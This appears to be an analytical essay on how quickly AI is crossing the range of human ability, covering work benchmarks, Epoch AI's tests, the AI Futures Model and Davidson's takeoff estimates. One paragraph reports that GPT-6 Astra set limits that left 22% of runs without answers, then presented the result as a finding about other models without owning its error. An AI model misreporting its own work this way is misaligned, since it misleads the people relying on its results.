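Success rates are much lower when AI has to deliver a finished product. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the index first came out. Better software for running the models as agents may explain some of the increase.

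The answer depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three tests of paid work as they stood in February 2026. The top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index, where projects take people 29 hours on average. It was 30% on a second test, where tasks took people about two hours, and 74% on a third, where they took about seven, so task length can't explain all of the variation. One difference is that the 30% test gives the AI much more information than it needs, so it has to work out what matters, as people in offices usually do. The 74% test supplies only the necessary information, as Mertens and colleagues did.

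Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. In an early attempt, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI some of the tasks in his job. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one of them, moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could do his whole job, even very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

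Epoch AI then built a larger test, with 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to a human colleague, and Epoch AI would consider a task safe to hand over only if an AI met all of them. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

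The failures were substantial. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models rather than identifying its own mistake. When asked for a graphic in the house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to understand.

Newer models didn't change the conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November 2026, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, and none met the employee standard.

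This is strong evidence that AI can't replace a researcher at Epoch AI, but weaker evidence about how many tasks it can do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will keep failing most of the test no matter how much work they have taken over.

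### Has AI passed the 20% mark?

None of these tests measures the pay-weighted share of cognitive tasks that Davidson's 20% mark refers to. Mertens and colleagues looked only at tasks that seemed suitable for language models, and the Remote Labor Index counts projects without weighting them by pay across the economy.

To turn the 60% success rate into a share of all cognitive work, we need two more numbers:

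**share AI can readily perform = share of pay for suitable tasks × share of those tasks that firms could hand over**

If, for illustration, suitable tasks accounted for half of all pay for cognitive work, AI would pass the 20% mark once firms could hand over 40% of those tasks. Whether a 60% success rate is enough depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If models nearly always succeed at 60% of the tasks and nearly always fail at the rest, firms could hand over the first group, and AI would have passed the mark. If models instead succeed about 60% of the time at every task, a person would have to check everything, and firms might not be able to hand over any of it. The study has at most two examples of each task, so it provides little evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

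Its results on reliability are less encouraging than the average. Up to the third quarter of 2025, the leading models reached 80% success only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less, while most tasks in the study take between one and ten hours. If progress has continued at the same pace, today's models should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour or two. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unusable first draft of a newsletter wastes a few minutes, but a wrong dose in a patient's notes could kill someone.

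Davidson's definition also gives firms a year to adapt. In that time they could connect the AI to their files, write better instructions and add automatic checks, which would remove some of the failures in tests like Epoch AI's. This favours a higher estimate. But the definition also counts all the thinking in manual and face-to-face work, where language models have had much less success.

Based on this evidence, AI is most likely near the 20% mark and may already have passed it, but I can't confidently name a date.

 

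Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reached a similar judgment after trying Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The model was still well below human level at important parts of many tasks, and the definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

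Surveys of workers can't show how quickly language models have crossed the human range, because they measure use of AI rather than its ability. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed adults reported that AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The match with Davidson's 20% is a coincidence, because the survey counts workers, and one small task is enough for a worker to be counted.

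### The village idiot and Einstein since 2025

Progress in language models has revived the dispute over Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that only a tiny gap separates the village idiot from Einstein. In 2025 a user on X called his chart of this gap "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but replied that it was "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey". He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

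In that reply, "distance" must mean time, since 7% of 75 years is about five years. Five years before the exchange, the leading language model was GPT-3. Yudkowsky also confirmed that the concession was about how long AI takes to get from one level to the other. Some defenders of the 2008 essay had pointed out that how quickly language models have progressed is not evidence against its main point, which is about the room for intelligence above Einstein's.

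Critics compare the five years with what people expected at the time. Bostrom quoted a forecast that AI would cross the gap in about a month, and five years is about 60 times as long. That is a serious error for anyone who planned around the forecast.

Another defence is that language models are the wrong kind of AI for the test. On this view, they quickly reach an ordinary human level by imitating text that people wrote, then slow down because there is much less text by geniuses to imitate. An AI that learned differently might not slow down there. But measured progress in language models hasn't clearly slowed. METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it.

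The same five years can look short or long, depending on the comparison:

| Yardstick | Result | How the gap looks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's 75-year history | About 7% | Small |
| The forecast of about a month | 60 times as long | Large |
| Share of the growth in training compute since the 1950s, in OOMs | About 17% | In between |

The last row assumes that the first learning programs used about a million FLOP. Training compute grew by about 21 OOMs between those programs and Grok 4. Five years at the recent rate of 0.7 OOMs a year accounts for 3.5 of those OOMs, or about 17%. This share is larger than 7% because training compute has grown faster in recent years than it did over most of AI's history.

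Yudkowsky's original comparison was with the climb from chimpanzee to village idiot, and the choice of skill matters most for this comparison. If GPT-2, from 2019, was at the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4o was at the village idiot's, that climb took about five years. In mathematics, the climb from GPT-4o to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took two and a half years, so the upper gap was smaller, as Yudkowsky expected. In the work that Epoch AI gives its own staff, AI has not reached the level of an ordinary employee in the same two and a half years.

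## Where do forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 use the spread of human ability?

Davidson used the range of human ability as one of several clues to the size of the gap. A newer forecast, the AI Futures Model, uses it as a unit for measuring how far AI is from superintelligence once it can do all of an AI company's coding. The unit is the difference between the median researcher and the best one. The model's forecasts therefore depend on how large that difference is and how quickly AI improves by that amount.

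The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts twice in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's authors, had earlier worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of human differences

The model first extrapolates AI's progress in coding to the point where a company could replace its whole coding staff with AI, a milestone called the automated coder. The first version relied on METR's measurements of the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The latest version also uses the revenue of AI companies and estimates of how much AI speeds up their programmers.

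Differences between people play almost no part at this stage, so the forecast can change a lot without new evidence about them. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo attributes these changes mostly to faster progress in coding.

A company with unlimited free coding would still have to decide which experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. The later stages therefore track research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. They have four main milestones:

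| Milestone | Level of ability |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher's taste and can fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the company's best researcher by twice the distance from its median researcher to its best |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Above the best humans by twice the distance from the median professional to the best, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

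The third milestone is similar to Davidson's full automation but more demanding, since Davidson required AI to match only a human professional. The authors call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

The definition of superintelligence depends on whom the human range includes. If only a few very talented people enter a profession, the median member is already close to the best, and twice the distance between them is not very large. The definition therefore uses the median of a hypothetical group, everyone who took the SAT, as if they had all trained professionally for the task. This makes professions comparable, but nobody can observe how good those people would have been.

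### From standard deviations to research taste

In the model, the taste of a researcher *z* SDs above the median is approximately:

**research taste = 3.7^(*z* / 3)**

Taste here means the average value of the experiments a researcher chooses. The median researcher scores 1 and a top researcher, about three standard deviations higher, scores 3.7, so the top researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much on average. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

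A superintelligent AI researcher is above the top researcher by twice the gap between the median and top researchers. That puts it three of these gaps, or about nine SDs, above the median. The formula gives it a taste of 3.7³, or about 50, but the model uses a lower figure because it also limits how good taste can get.

One reader, who had gone through the model with some of its authors, doubted that anyone could know whether an AI nine SDs above the median would have research ideas 50 times better. The authors replied that the limits slow the growth, and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. That is a fair defence of the formula up to 3.7 SDs, but most of the distance to a superintelligent AI researcher lies beyond the best human.

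The reader also questioned how the model combines the taste of different researchers. In the model, AI replaces the people it is better than, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. If human taste follows the formula, that average starts at only about 1.1 times the median, because few people are near the top. Replacing the whole staff with AI as good as a top researcher would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4.

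But the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else, so a company may already get much more from their taste than a simple average implies. If so, it would gain less from AI that only matched them. The authors had planned to try a different average but ran out of time. They thought a realistic version would have to track how much computing power each person and AI controls, which would be much more complicated.

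### Where the 3.7 and the rate of improvement come from

The figure of 3.7 is based largely on judgment. *AI 2027* had put the taste of a company's best researchers at about three times that of its median researchers. In the 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, which was already close to Kokotajlo's. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, chose 4.35.

The authors also checked the shape of the formula against survey answers from 12 people. If each SD multiplies taste by the same amount, the gain per SD should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. In the median answer, the ratio of the two was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100, both close to the expected value of 1. But the authors warn readers to take the survey "with a huge grain of salt". It covers only the first three of the nine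 SDs, and it records opinions rather than experimental results.

The model's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves is based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. In Lifland's median case from December 2025, doubling effective compute improves taste by about 19%, which is equivalent to 1.35 SDs per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate of about one SD per OOM, which he based on exams and contests.

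At 1.35 standard deviations per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, AI needs about 2.3 more OOMs to go from the median researcher's taste to a top researcher's, and another 4.6 to become a superintelligent AI researcher. If effective compute kept growing by 1.2 OOMs a year, the first step would take about two years and the second almost four. Both steps can go faster in the model because AI speeds up research along the way.

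The model is weakest where it infers progress in taste from progress in other skills. AI crossed the human range far faster on ImageNet than in chess, so the average over several skills is a poor guide to any particular one. The groups of people being compared also differ. An SD among people taking an exam is probably larger than an SD among researchers at a leading AI company, who are all unusually able. If the exam SD were twice as large, AI that gained one SD on the exam scale would gain two on the company's scale, and the model's rate would be too low.

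Evaluators have begun to test research taste directly. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research tasks with checkable answers. Under Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, AI would not match the taste of the median researcher at an AI company until about May 2030. P-Zero's results led Lifland to increase the assumed rate of improvement in taste by about a tenth.

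TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark for judgments that are hard to check, compares models' assessments of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. People often disagree about which proposals are good, so the designers looked for cases of agreement.

Some decisions in AI research are easy to check and others aren't. If AI's taste is improving quickly only where answers can be checked, a single rate of improvement for research taste will be too low for the easily checked decisions and too high for the rest.

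Another critic of the model argued that researchers get their taste from running experiments, and that this taste goes out of date as the field moves on. In the model, AI's taste depends only on effective compute. If the critic is right, an AI that runs many experiments could improve faster than the model predicts, but it would also have to keep relearning what makes a good experiment.

### How much the rate of improvement matters

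The rate of improvement in taste largely determines whether AI research keeps accelerating without more chips. Better taste produces better software, which raises effective compute and improves taste again. But new ideas also get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, researchers must put in about 24% more effective effort after each doubling of software efficiency to keep progress at the same speed. Progress speeds up if each doubling improves taste by more than 24%, but slows down if the improvement is only 19%.

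The authors measure this by how long AI takes to double its contribution to the speed of research. With taste as the only thing improving, each doubling in Lifland's original median case takes 20% longer than the one before. The other rows below show what happens if we put in the forecasters' newer estimates and leave everything else as it was:

| Estimates used | Top researcher's taste | Gain in taste per doubling of effective compute | Time for each successive doubling |
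|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 19% | 20% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 4 | 22% | 7% longer |
| Halstead, 2026 | 4.35 | 28% | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 4 | 30% | 11% shorter |

The forecasters therefore disagree enough to change the outcome from slowing to accelerating progress. Lifland's uncertainty in the original model covered both outcomes. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

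Even without this acceleration, AI can reach superintelligence, because companies keep buying chips. The median simulation took about five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence. The transition took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Lifland's overall forecast was faster, with a 60% chance of less than three years, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production.

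The published sensitivity analysis found that the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how fast taste improves. Six other inputs could also make it longer than six and a half years. Three of them concern the human range: how much better top researchers are than the median researcher, how good the automated coder's taste is at the start, and how far beyond the best researcher AI must go, measured in multiples of the median-to-top gap, before it can match top experts at everything.

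The length of the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, also depends on when it starts. The reader who questioned the formula noticed that changing an assumption about coding lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, even though coding was supposed to affect only the first stage. One of the authors delayed the automated coder to about the beginning of 2040 in two ways and got four years and two months both times. The author attributed this to companies adding chips more slowly in later years, which makes a later takeoff slower. An earlier forecast for automated coding can therefore shorten the takeoff even if the human-range estimates stay the same.

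A simpler model suggests that very fast progress doesn't require AI with superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adapts the AI Futures Model using deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. If the model is right, errors in the taste formula may affect when AI becomes extremely powerful more than whether it does.

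### Davidson's estimate of a software intelligence explosion

In 2025 Davidson also studied what happens when AI takes over AI research and improves its own software, with no increase in chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating. His estimate depends on how much faster progress is when researchers are smarter, so it too draws on differences between people.

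Davidson converts gains in researchers' ability into equivalent increases in their number. In his illustration, raising ability by one SD has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that each further SD multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, so six SDs would make progress about 11 times as fast.

This can't be literally true, because no number of average researchers could do everything a genius can, and adding more people eventually stops helping. Davidson accepts both points but hopes the errors roughly cancel, since the model treats better researchers as extra people but also lets extra people keep helping without limit. The AI Futures Project considers the number of workers a much less natural unit than research taste.

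Davidson's median estimates imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. He checked this by combining *AI 2027*'s survey of researchers at AI companies with Greenblatt's estimate of the gap in effective compute between weaker and stronger experts. His initial result was only 1.5 times as fast, but it changed after a commenter found a mistake.

The survey suggested that progress would be 2.5 times as fast if a real company could replace all its researchers with people as good as its best, and 6.25 times as fast if an imaginary company with only median researchers did the same. Davidson had used 2.5, but a real company already has some top researchers. AI that improves from median to top level is more like the imaginary company, because all the copies improve together. Using 6.25 raised the result from 1.5 to 2.2.

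Both results imply that AI needs about 2.3 OOMs to go from the median researcher's level to the top, the same distance as in Lifland's median case. Over that distance, Davidson's original fourfold gain per OOM would make a company of top researchers about 24 times as fast as one of median researchers, far above the 6.25 in the survey. The commenter thought the fourfold figure was still within the plausible range. In Greenblatt's estimate, part of each OOM goes to running more and faster copies of the AI, so putting all of it into quality would bring the two figures closer together.

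Davidson saw another reason why the gain might be larger beyond the human range. An AI smarter than every human could easily find many ideas that nobody has been able to find before. A top human researcher has less of this advantage, because others of similar ability have already looked. He suggested testing this by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, and guessed that the comparison would raise the estimate.

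The survey also supports the objection to the AI Futures Model's simple average. If an all-top company is 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one, but only 2.5 times as fast as a real one, then the real company is 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one. The AI Futures Model puts a real company's taste at only about 1.1 times the median. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the survey covers more than taste, but the difference suggests that the best researchers contribute much more than their share of the staff.

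### Rank order or standard deviations beyond the best human

Once AI has passed the best human, forecasters have to choose a scale for measuring how much better it is. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, better software will increase its effective compute by about 6 orders of magnitude. Part of that gain goes into running about 700 times as many copies, each nearly four times as fast. The rest makes each copy smarter, by an amount that depends heavily on the rule used to estimate it.

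Under the rank rule, each OOM divides an AI's rank in its profession by 20, and under the SD rule it adds 1.2 SDs. To describe ranks better than first, Greenblatt imagines searching many copies of the Earth for the best person in a profession of two million. The table shows the result for an AI that starts slightly below the best human in a typical research field:

| | Rank rule | SD rule |
|---|---|---|
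| Improvement from 6 OOMs | Rank improves about 64 million times | 7.2 SDs |
| Final level | Best of roughly a million Earths | About 6 SDs above the best human |
| Earths needed to find someone that good | About a million | About 3 × 10²¹ |

The rules diverge because, in a normal distribution, each additional SD of ability is rarer by a larger factor than the last. Someone six SDs above the median would be the best of about 500 Earths, and someone seven SDs above would be the best of about 400,000. The SD rule adds the same amount of ability with each OOM, so each OOM improves the AI's rank by a larger factor than the one before.

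Greenblatt prefers SDs above the human range, mainly because of Go. The best Go program that developers could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP might be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute beyond the point where AI overtook the best human. If the gap is 5 OOMs, then under the rank rule the program would be as good as the best player from about three million Earths, but Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

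This is a good reason to think the rank rule is too slow, but it doesn't show that the SD rule is right. The physical limits of the brain probably prevent anyone from being more than about seven to nine SDs above the median, and Greenblatt's AI ends up around eleven. At that level, SDs no longer describe any possible person, and extra ability might make little practical difference in some kinds of work.

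Greenblatt also suggests extrapolating directly from the time AI takes to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few. If this takes two years at normal speed, and AI makes five years' worth of progress in the year after it automates research, then it would improve in that year by two and a half times the gap between the median employee and the best few. That is enough to pass the AI Futures Model's threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher.

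The answer changes if AI was already speeding up research while it covered the first distance. If that took one calendar year, with progress running at three times the normal speed, the distance equals three years of normal progress. Five years of normal progress would then cover only 1.7 times that distance, which is not enough. Forecasters can't use this method with confidence until AI has covered the first distance, because they need to know how long it took.

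### The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

A 2025 rerun of Davidson's 2023 model also used the effective FLOP gap. It left the gap at 4 orders of magnitude from 20% to 100% automation, and another 2 from 1% to 20%, but changed two other inputs. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, based on Epoch AI's newer figures, and assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development.

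That second change gives the gap a new role. Davidson had estimated the compute needed for full automation separately, at 10³⁶ FLOP. The rerun instead starts from the effective compute of the AI of late 2024, about 10²⁷ FLOP, and adds the part of the gap that AI has yet to cross. Going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.4 OOMs on Davidson's scale, which gives roughly 2 × 10³² FLOP. Full automation therefore needs nearly 4 OOMs less than Davidson thought, and it comes much sooner:

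| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The rerun gives an average date of 2030 after allowing for limits on spending and a range of scenarios. The time from 20% to 100% automation falls from about four years to two or three.

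In the rerun of Davidson's model, a wider gap delays full automation, whereas in the original it brought the date forward. The rerun fixes the starting point, so each extra order of magnitude (OOM) in the gap adds an OOM to the compute needed for full automation. The aggressive scenario uses a gap of 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% automation, and the conservative one uses 8. Together with different assumptions about growth and current ability, the wider gap moves full automation from 2026 in the aggressive scenario to about 2035 or 2036 in the conservative one.

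The starting estimate of 2.5% is hard to check. Its author chose it from a range of 1% to 10%, partly because AI could match researchers on some engineering tasks that took a few hours. But the result isn't very sensitive to this choice. With the gap unchanged, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% lowers the compute needed for full automation by about 1.5 OOMs, or a little under a year and a half of growth at the newer rate. Changing the gap from 4.5 to 8 OOMs has more than twice the effect.

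The aggressive scenario has already failed, because AI will not be able to do every task by the end of 2026. The central scenario, in which AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by then, is still plausible. If it came true, it would confirm the estimates of growth and current ability, but it would not test the gap of 4 orders of magnitude between 20% and 100%. The rerun uses Davidson's figure for that gap without a new review of the evidence from brains and games.
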